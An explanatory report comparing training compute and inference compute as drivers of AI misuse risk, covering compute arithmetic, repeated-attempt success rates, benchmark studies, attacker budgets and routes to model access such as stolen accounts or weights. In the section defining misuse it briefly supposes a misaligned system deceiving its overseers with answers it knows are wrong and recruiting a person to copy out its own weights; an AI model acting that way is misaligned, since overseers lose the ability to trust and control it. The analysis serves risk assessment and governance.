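# Training compute and inference compute as sources of AI misuse risk

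## Training compute, inference compute and the cost of misuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its capability depends on both training compute, which is all the computation used to produce the model, and inference compute, which is the computation used to run the finished model on a task. Developers have increased both, and the resulting models can find flaws in software, write malicious code and give expert-level laboratory advice. These abilities are useful to engineers and biologists, but also to criminal groups and hostile states. Governments that want to prevent misuse have to decide which kind of compute to monitor. A rule about very large training runs applies to a few companies, while a rule about running models could apply to anyone with a computer and an account. The choice therefore depends largely on which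 kind of compute does more to make dangerous abilities available to people who mean harm.

### How developers make and run a model

Language models are trained on text that software has split into tokens, fragments of words that the model handles as single units. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model (loosely called its parameters). In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this stage takes weeks or months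 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model's weights stay on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, so outsiders can only send requests and receive output.

Post-training follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm rewards outputs that succeed, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a computer program that works. The model has to run to practise, so reinforcement learning involves a good deal of inference during training, which means running a model inside the developer's laboratory to produce data or practice for training the next one. This still counts as training compute, because the developer uses it before anyone uses the resulting model. Another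 technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on the other's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both techniques for the open-weight model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Distillation can also be a cheap way to catch up with another developer. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have distilled with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

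Inference happens each time someone uses a trained model. Older models began answering immediately, but reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example in 2024, first write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, which takes more computation. For most of the past decade, large gains in ability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, more of the gains were coming from post-training and extra computation during inference, although larger training runs still helped.

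Agents use the most inference compute. They are models joined to software that lets them run commands, browse the web and keep notes over many steps. People who test agents usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the task. Input, output and intermediate reasoning all counted towards the total. A model can hold only so much text at once, so whenever the running record passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced its earlier parts and the attempt continued. Testers can use inference compute on one long attempt (serial inference) or on several separate ones (parallel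 inference). Either way, the score may reach a plateau, where more inference compute no longer raises it.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse is deliberate harm by a person or group using a model, whereas in misalignment the model itself acts against the people who operate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes the two by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. A hacker who directs a model against critical infrastructure is an example of misuse, while a system that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong is an example of misalignment. Real cases can involve both. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy out its own weights.

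Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent, which would exclude a government that builds a model to attack somebody with it. The broader definition includes that government, though it is an unusual misuser because it has to pay for the training as well as the attack.

A model that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible, so better-behaved models would not end misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

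A model's contribution to misuse is its uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or dual-use task with the model than without it. A dual-use task has both peaceful and harmful applications. High test scores do not guarantee uplift. A model might answer every question in a virology exam and still add little if its users could have found the answers elsewhere or have no laboratory to use them in.

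### Two estimates and an example

Both kinds of compute have the same unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The totals are so large that the useful comparison is in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two rules of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues are enough for that:

- Running a model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.
- Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

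N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 2 arises because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training starts with the same forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. A backward pass then computes how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, bringing the total to about 6N. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) likewise counts one training step as three forward passes. The 6 is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a usual range of 5 to 8.

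Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active for a given token. Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference economics of language models* that N, which determines the amount of arithmetic, is the number of active parameters in these models.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the trained model then makes one attempt at a task with a budget of 50 million tokens (roughly 35 million words), the attempt takes 10^19 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. This is about a millionth of the training compute. A machine doing 10^15 operations a second would need some 285 years for the training run and a little under three hours for the attempt.

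The ratio of training compute to the compute used in one attempt doesn't depend on the model's size. Dividing 6ND by 2NT, where T is the number of tokens in the attempt, leaves 3D/T, so a model ten times larger needs ten times more compute for both training and running. Training takes far more compute because the training text is so much longer than any single attempt. The ratio is similar for a real model. The larger version of DeepSeek's model has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. A 50-million-token attempt would take it about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or one two-millionth as much.

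### What the estimates leave out

The figure of 2N per token leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. Kaplan and colleagues put this extra work at 2 × L × n × d operations per token, where L is the number of layers in the model, n is the length of the context in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). In a standard design, N is about 12 × L × d², so the extra work is n/(12d) times 2N, and the two are equal when the context length in tokens is twelve times the model's width. A model with 83 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 100 billion parameters and reaches that point at 120,000 tokens. If its context kept filling up to 130,000 tokens, as in the AISI experiments, the attempt would take about twice the simple estimate, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Newer designs reduce this extra work. At a context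 of a million tokens, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor did.

With cached input, by contrast, 2N per token can overstate the actual arithmetic many times over if the token budget counts repeated input each time. An agent works in steps, and at each step its software typically sends the model the whole record so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 steps the model has received 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, about 5 million in all, of which only 100,000 were new. A host that stores its intermediate results, as DeepSeek's system can on disk, does not have to process the old text again.

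Estimating training compute by applying 6ND to the pre-training text leaves out reinforcement learning. This omission used to be small, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. If so, the formula counts only about half of that model's training compute.

These corrections do not come close to closing the gap, which is a factor of almost a million. Even if long contexts double the compute used in the attempt, the training run still uses about 450,000 times as much, and caching and reinforcement learning both widen the difference.

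Converting FLOP into money is harder, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory as well as do arithmetic with them. Erdil shows that a host keeps its costs down by serving many requests each time it reads the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone, one request at a time, can't share the cost this way. They also need enough memory for the entire model, which for DeepSeek's is 1.6 trillion parameters, even though only 49 billion are active on any one token.

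### Who pays for what

The developer pays for training once, while someone who misuses the model pays only for their attempts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that attempts at hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

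An attacker pays little or none of the cost of training a model, however they get it. Someone who downloads open weights or steals closed ones uses a model that somebody else paid to train, but still has to pay to run it. A customer of a closed model may contribute to the cost of training through the price, but shares that cost with every other customer. Erdil notes that across the industry, the combined cost of running models for all their users has come to match, and sometimes exceed, the cost of training them, but one attacker's share of that running cost is tiny.

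Because attempts can fail, an attacker's cost is better measured per success, as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $200. If the model never succeeds, no budget is large enough. Training compute therefore affects the attacker's cost too, although the attacker never pays for it. A better-trained model may succeed in two attempts where an older one took twenty, or succeed where the older one always failed.

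Whether training compute or inference compute matters more therefore splits into three questions: what determines the hardest task a model can do at any budget, how much a single attacker must spend to reach that level of ability, and where controls can limit misuse.

Training compute could set the upper limit on what misusers can achieve, and the price of inference could determine how many people get near that limit. Similarly, McFadyen and colleagues note that test scores at very large inference budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while scores at small budgets indicate what everyone else could. A government might sensibly regulate training even if it believed that inference mattered more, because a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide, whereas a ten-dollar attempt at misuse can look much like any other customer's work. Several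 laws already impose duties above a threshold of training compute. In the terms of Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), such thresholds regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses, and Ord argues that growing reliance on inference could undermine them.

The evidence on these questions varies widely in kind. Controlled experiments with larger token budgets, and theory checked against benchmark scores, mostly help estimate the limit of what a model can do. Prices show what an attempt costs, but not whether it would work outside a test. Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, but usually on a substitute for the harmful task. Records of real attacks include only those that someone noticed. The evidence on controls consists of the texts of laws and engineers' assessments of proposals, many of them untried.

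## How far longer running can replace larger training

People who misuse a model can't change how much compute its developer spent on training, but they can decide how long to run it. How much they gain from running it longer depends on how much extra inference compute the model needs to perform as well as one with ten times more training compute. If it needs little extra, and this holds over a wide range, someone with a mediocre model and enough money can match the best models available. If this holds only over a narrow range, the most dangerous abilities stay with whoever can use the most heavily trained models.

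### The exchange rate

Villalobos and Atkinson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the rate in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their figures for the largest trade that each technique allows, in orders of magnitude:

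| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |

Game-playing programs use tree search, exploring many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Developers reduce the compute needed to run a model through overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than its size would normally justify, and pruning, which removes the less useful weights.

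Inference compute can replace by far the most training compute when a model makes repeated attempts at a task whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or fails them. On such tasks, a model could match one trained with a thousand times more compute by using a million times more inference compute. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts make up for only a tenfold difference in training compute.

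On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give equal performance form a roughly L-shaped curve. Near the bend, each kind of compute can replace some of the other. Along the vertical part, training compute is so low that even huge increases in inference compute make up for very little of it, and along the horizontal part, inference compute is so low that extra training does little to replace it. The range where one can replace the other often covers a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI.

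A developer pays for both training and inference, so it should roughly balance the two, as Epoch AI shows. Suppose that ten times more training compute lets a model perform equally well with ten times less inference compute. A developer that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on running the model for all its customers could then spend 10 on each instead, and deliver the same performance for 20 units rather than 101. Misusers don't need to balance the two, because somebody else has already paid for the training. They can also concentrate on a single task, and so spend thousands of times more on inference than a developer would choose as the default for millions of customers.

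Ord gives an example of what such concentrated use might achieve, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The extra inference makes up for a factor of 1,000 in training compute. This fits the range he takes from Villalobos and Atkinson, in which ten times more inference compute is equivalent to three to ten times more pre-training. Across that range, making up for a factor of 1,000 in training would take between 1,000 and about two million times more inference compute.

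The benefit of longer running also depends on the number of tasks. Someone who has stolen a model and wants information that would help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon needs it to perform well on only a few tasks, and Ord points out that more models could then be good enough. A criminal who wants to run thousands of frauds at once gains much less from longer running, because if each task takes a hundred times more inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

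Ord cautions that current techniques often plateau after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Developers are doing that work, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But in Ord's example, a model with a thousandth of the training compute would have to make good use of the full 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. He still expects the most capable models to be those trained with a great deal of compute.

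### Repeated attempts

The arithmetic of repeated attempts helps explain why plateaus occur. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on one attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. In general, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, notes that with only 1/p attempts (100 in this example), the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

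Better training raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model with p = 10% needs only 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. But the weaker model's attempts may take less compute. Under the usual rule for spending training compute efficiently, a developer with 100 times more of it trains a model ten times larger on ten times more text, and the larger model uses ten times more compute per token. The smaller model can therefore make ten attempts with the compute the larger one uses for one. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined training and repeated attempts in a single formula and fitted it to 106 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They found that a developer who expects many attempts per task should train a much smaller model, on much more text, than the usual rule recommends.

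All this assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that misreads a task the same way every time gains nothing from trying again. Making the attempts deliberately different helps, but the gain is limited. *QuasiMoTTo* includes a proof that if a sampling method leaves each attempt's chance of success at p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k × p. At p = 1%, a 95% chance of success therefore takes at least 95 attempts, however they are varied.

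If a model's chance p of solving a task in one attempt is zero, its chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k, is 1 for every k, so more attempts don't help. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that, across a collection of tasks, the unsolved share falls towards the share for which p is exactly zero as attempts increase, but never drops below it.

An average success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on every task in a test. With 50 attempts at each, it would solve more than 99% of the tasks. Another model might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the others. Its average is also 10%, but it would solve no more tasks with 50 attempts than with one. Roberts and colleagues show that putting an average into the formula for repeated attempts can overstate success but never understate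 it.

A tester can't observe that p is zero, only that a model has failed so far. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems on which a model had failed 128 times out of 128. A fresh set of 128 attempts solved about 19.5% of them. A run of 128 failures is compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%. At that rate, someone with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Safety testers who stop after a few dozen failures therefore have only weak evidence about what a persistent misuser could do.

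*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, each with 9 billion parameters, with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, on tasks in which an agent operates a computer through text commands. On the easier of two sets of tasks, 32 attempts raised the success rate of the small model Tmax-9B from 55.1% to 84.0%, above GLM-5.2's 72.8% with one attempt. On the harder set, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts only matched a single attempt by GLM-5.2, at about 62%. GLM-5.2 also improved with more attempts, reaching 92.0% on the easier set with 32. To benefit from repeated attempts, someone also has to recognise the successful one.

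Those scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that successful attempts can be identified perfectly. The researchers also took 32 attempts per task by the other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and had each model pick the attempt most likely to have worked. On the easier set, random picks would have solved 42.0% of the tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's picks solved 54.2%, GLM-5.2's picks solved 64.6%, and perfect picks would have solved 85.0%. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. So weaker models succeed less often and are also worse at identifying their successes.

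The need to check results limits a misuser more for some kinds of harm than for others. Someone trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. Checking advice about a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and time. Repeated attempts should therefore be a better substitute for larger training in cyberattacks than in biology.

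### Testing the theory on published scores

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses benchmark results to test whether running models for longer would undermine the training limits in a proposed treaty. It combines scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four main tests cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. The paper sorts each test's results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averages the ten best scores in each band.

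Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and eventually levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, but returns still diminished in every period. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend over time. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, except on the long-document test.

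A comparison like this can't isolate the effect of training compute. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better data and methods, which may explain some of their advantage. The same analysis includes a cleaner comparison between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23) but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the two use similar amounts of compute per token when run.

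The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of longer running varied between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained 5.15 times as much as gpt-oss-20b from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how well agents deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each gain was estimated from just two settings, low and high effort, so a small error in one score could considerably change the ratio between the models' gains. McFadyen and colleagues also found that the benefit of larger token budgets varied sharply between tests.

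Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The token figures behind that estimate give a lower number. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a ratio of 25. Even 1.16 is approximate, because each group of models covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the training compute of individual models in the two groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

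Token counts are also an imperfect measure of FLOP, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. If the models with ten times more training compute were about three times larger, as the usual rule implies, each of their tokens took about three times more computation. In that case the less-trained models used 14 times more tokens but only about 4.5 times more FLOP. Longer outputs take more computation per token, which would raise that FLOP figure. The difference in model size could matter to a misuser, because catching up by running a less-trained model longer would take less computation than the token counts suggest.

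The post also contradicts itself about hard tasks. In discussing governance, Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, because larger models gain more per token there. But if larger models gain more from each extra token, extra tokens increase their advantage over smaller ones. In the gpt-oss comparison, the smaller model gained as much as the larger one, or more, mostly on the easier benchmarks. Longer running can be very valuable on a hard task and still be a poor substitute for training, because it may take a well-trained model to benefit from it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result. In its simplified mathematical model, extra inference compute beats extra training when the task is fairly easy and a good method of scoring answers is available, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets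 harder.

This matters for misuse because the most harmful tasks are often hard ones. If the pattern holds for them, a weaker model would be least able to catch up on the most dangerous tasks. But the evidence so far comes from one pair of models and a few benchmarks, and at least one experiment, on a single puzzle, points the other way. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four models from the Qwen3.5 family, with between 27 billion and 397 billion total parameters, worked on a shape-packing puzzle for up to 50 million tokens. The largest model started well ahead and reached its plateau sooner, but the best scores were similar at every size, between 0.67 and 0.71. The smaller models were much less consistent, so they depended more on taking the best of several attempts.

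Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ less about the exchange rate than the framing of the post suggests. Making up for a factor of 1,000 in training would take about 3,000 times more tokens if each order of magnitude of training is worth 1.16 orders of magnitude of tokens, and about 16,000 times more if it is worth 1.4. Ord's factor of 10,000 lies between these figures. The two writers disagree about how soon plateaus limit the gains from longer running. Ruiloba Portilla takes the diminishing returns in every period as a sign that each level of training has an upper limit, which somewhat weakens the worry that a 10^24 model could imitate a 10^27 one. Ord accepts that plateaus exist but stresses that developers keep raising them, and the later peaks in Ruiloba Portilla's data support that point.

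The scores can't settle the disagreement. They come from single runs in which models reasoned for longer or shorter times, and they exclude repeated attempts with a way of checking the answers, as Ruiloba Portilla notes. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that longer running could replace the most training with this method, and a patient misuser with a checkable goal would probably choose it. The tests also lean towards science and mathematics.

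### How much recent progress came from longer running

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (autumn 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from running them for longer. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different output lengths and measured how far below the line the earlier model fell. That gap is the benefit of reinforcement learning at equal output length. He attributed the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

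On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 6 percentage points with output length unchanged, and outputs up to 30 times longer added another 28 points. Longer running thus accounted for 82% of the gain, compared with 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a set of mock math competition problems. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company.

Longer running could not have produced most of these gains without new training. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of the longer outputs, so a percentage split hides how the two kinds of compute worked together. He estimates that reinforcement learning brought the total training compute of the first reasoning models to only about 1.01 times that of the models they started from. This increase of about 1% made it worthwhile to run a model for 30 times longer, but it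 would barely change a count of training FLOP.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from running models longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is about half as steep, matching the full gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord also cites estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more pre-training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Achieving the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take a million times more compute. He concludes that the gains available from reinforcement learning with little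 extra compute are nearly exhausted, which leaves longer running as the main way to turn more compute into better performance.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but disputes how far the rest of the argument holds. The slopes come from a few points on a company's charts, and one study found that a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly each year. Most importantly for misuse, Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, training raised p in the formula for repeated attempts from zero or a negligible value.

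Ord's argument also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but it sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. One commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and benefited from two years of research all at once. If so, the new pace may not last, but the gains still came from training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

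As Kaplan explains, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it measures only part of what training contributes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, while Ord's method would probably attribute much of it to o3's longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and traced it to reasoning models, in which the effects of reinforcement learning and longer outputs are hard to separate. Ord's percentages are therefore best read as a description of the first reasoning models, not as evidence that training has stopped mattering.

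### Inference that becomes training

Developers can also use long runs to produce a better model. Ord describes a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer first gives a model far more inference compute than usual so that it performs better (amplification), then trains a new model to perform equally well without the extra compute (distillation). The new model is the starting point for the next round.

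The best-known precedent is DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games. It started with a randomly weighted neural network that suggested moves for a given position and estimated which player would win. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games against each other, using a tree search that called the network thousands of times to look ahead. Play with the search was much stronger than the network's unaided suggestions. The network then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games.

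After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it leveled off at an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale of playing strength where the best human players score in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional, because training had taught it to do immediately much of what had required search. The other 2,130 points still depended on inference compute during the game, so distilling search into the network did not make longer running unnecessary.

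The cycle may not work as well for language models. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so it is easy to tell good training data from bad. Mathematics and programming have similar checks, but most other work does not. Ord warns that the process might plateau quickly or need a larger model at every step, and as of October 2025 he had not seen a laboratory use it successfully for language models. He does cite reports that OpenAI may have taken a single step of the cycle by training o3 on data from many runs of o1. DeepSeek took a broadly similar step when it distilled several specialist models into one.

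Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect evidence of the full cycle. The ratio of models' size to the size the usual rule recommends for their training compute has been falling to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, and the cost of running models has fallen sharply. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. But developers would also choose small models trained on a great deal of text simply to save money on inference, as Roberts and colleagues show. The conditions for the cycle exist, as Ruiloba Portilla says, but the data can't show whether anyone is running it.

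Even a single round of distillation shifts the expense of an ability from customers to the developer. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, 100,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each would take about 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the compute for pre-training. At the roughly $10 that AISI reported for an attempt of that length, they would cost about a million dollars. A large developer could easily afford this and could train a new model on only the successful attempts. If distillation works, customers of the new model, including any who misuse it, can do in one or two attempts what used to take hundreds. The developer's long runs then count as training compute, and a limit on how long customers may run a model would not restrict them.

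## Who could afford to misuse a model

Almost anyone who wants to misuse a model could afford to run a leading one for a while, though very few could afford to train one. Individuals, criminal groups and states differ in how much inference compute they can buy and which models they can access. Both depend on prices, which have been changing quickly.

### What attackers have spent

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts possible attackers into five bands by budget, with boundaries based on what past attacks cost in 2026 dollars. The table below adds the number of attempts that the top budget in each band would buy at $10 each, roughly what AISI reported for a long attempt at a hacking task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, so each budget also implies the lowest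 p that would give the attacker that chance.

| Budget | Past operation in this band | Attempts at $10 | Lowest workable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP, 2010 (at most $75) | 100 | 3% |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombings in Germany, 2006 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| $50,000 to $1 million | 11 September attacks, 2001 (about $900,000) | 100,000 | 0.003% |
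| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | 1 million | 0.0003% |
| Over $10 million | Chemical weapons programme of the Aum Shinrikyo sect (about $69 million) | More than 1 million | Lower still |

These figures assume that attempts are independent, that the attacker can check the results, and that the price holds for other tasks. On those assumptions, extra money helps with tasks that the model rarely completes successfully. It gives a rich attacker little advantage over a poor one if the model succeeds half the time, and none if the model never succeeds.

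Most terrorists have had little money to spend. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Some developers plan for richer attackers. The AI company Magic's safety policy, for example, describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of compute. Zhang argues that testers should state their assumptions about attackers in advance, because these affect choices such as whether to give a model 5 attempts at a task or 100.

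For a criminal group, profit often matters more than the size of its budget. If each successful fraud costs $200 in inference, a victim who would lose only $150 isn't worth attacking. If prices fall thirteenfold, the cost drops to about $15 and the same victim becomes profitable. Cheaper inference could therefore lead criminals to attack smaller targets, even if it gave them no new abilities.

States can outspend everyone else on inference. Some can also train their own models, in which case they pay for both training and inference. Zhang puts training a leading model in the top band.

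### Four routes to a capable model

Anyone who wants to misuse a model without training one has to get access to somebody else's. In all four main routes to access, the developer has already paid for the training.

| Route | Who bears the training cost | Who bears the inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a closed model | The developer, which recovers some of it from all its customers | The misuser, through the price |
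| Running an open-weight model | The developer that released it | The misuser, who buys or rents chips |
| Using a stolen account | The developer and its paying customers | The account's owner or the provider |
| Stealing weights | The developer that lost them | The thief, who buys or rents chips |

Paying for access to a closed model has the lowest upfront cost. According to Zhang, a basic subscription to Anthropic's Claude cost $20 a month in April 2026. Heavier use costs more, and Ord notes that OpenAI charges ten times more for access to the model versions that use the most inference compute. A misuser who takes this route also faces the developer's account checks and monitoring.

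Open weights are free to download, but the largest models need expensive hardware. DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters, at half a byte each, take up 800 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. Zhang puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000, so the chips alone would cost about $400,000. A state or a successful ransomware group could afford that, but most individuals could not. Renting is far cheaper for occasional use. Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, charged $3 per million output tokens in April 2026, so 50 million tokens would cost $150. But a host can refuse to serve a user, so renting gives up part of the independence that open weights offer.

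A stolen account is the only one of these routes in which the misuser pays for neither training nor inference compute. The misuser still has to obtain the account and replace it when the owner or the provider notices. A spending limit or an unusually large bill could end access quickly, so stolen accounts probably suit short bursts of work better than sustained operations.

Stealing weights is the hardest route. The research organisation RAND, in a classification that Zhang summarises, divides would-be thieves into five levels:

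1. amateurs
2. professional opportunists, such as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations
5. the most capable of those institutions in their top-priority operations

According to Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a serious threat of model theft at the level of a cybercrime syndicate. Anyone who did steal a model would still need the chips to run it.

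### If inference stays expensive

Ord argues that heavier reliance on inference would make stolen weights less valuable to anyone operating at scale. Suppose a developer charges $20 per task, of which $2 pays for running the model and $18 goes towards training it. A thief with the weights pays only the $2, a saving of 90%. If a later model needs 100 times as much inference per task, running it costs $200 and the developer charges $218, so the thief saves only about 8%. Open weights would also lose value, since a free model attracts fewer users if it is expensive to run.

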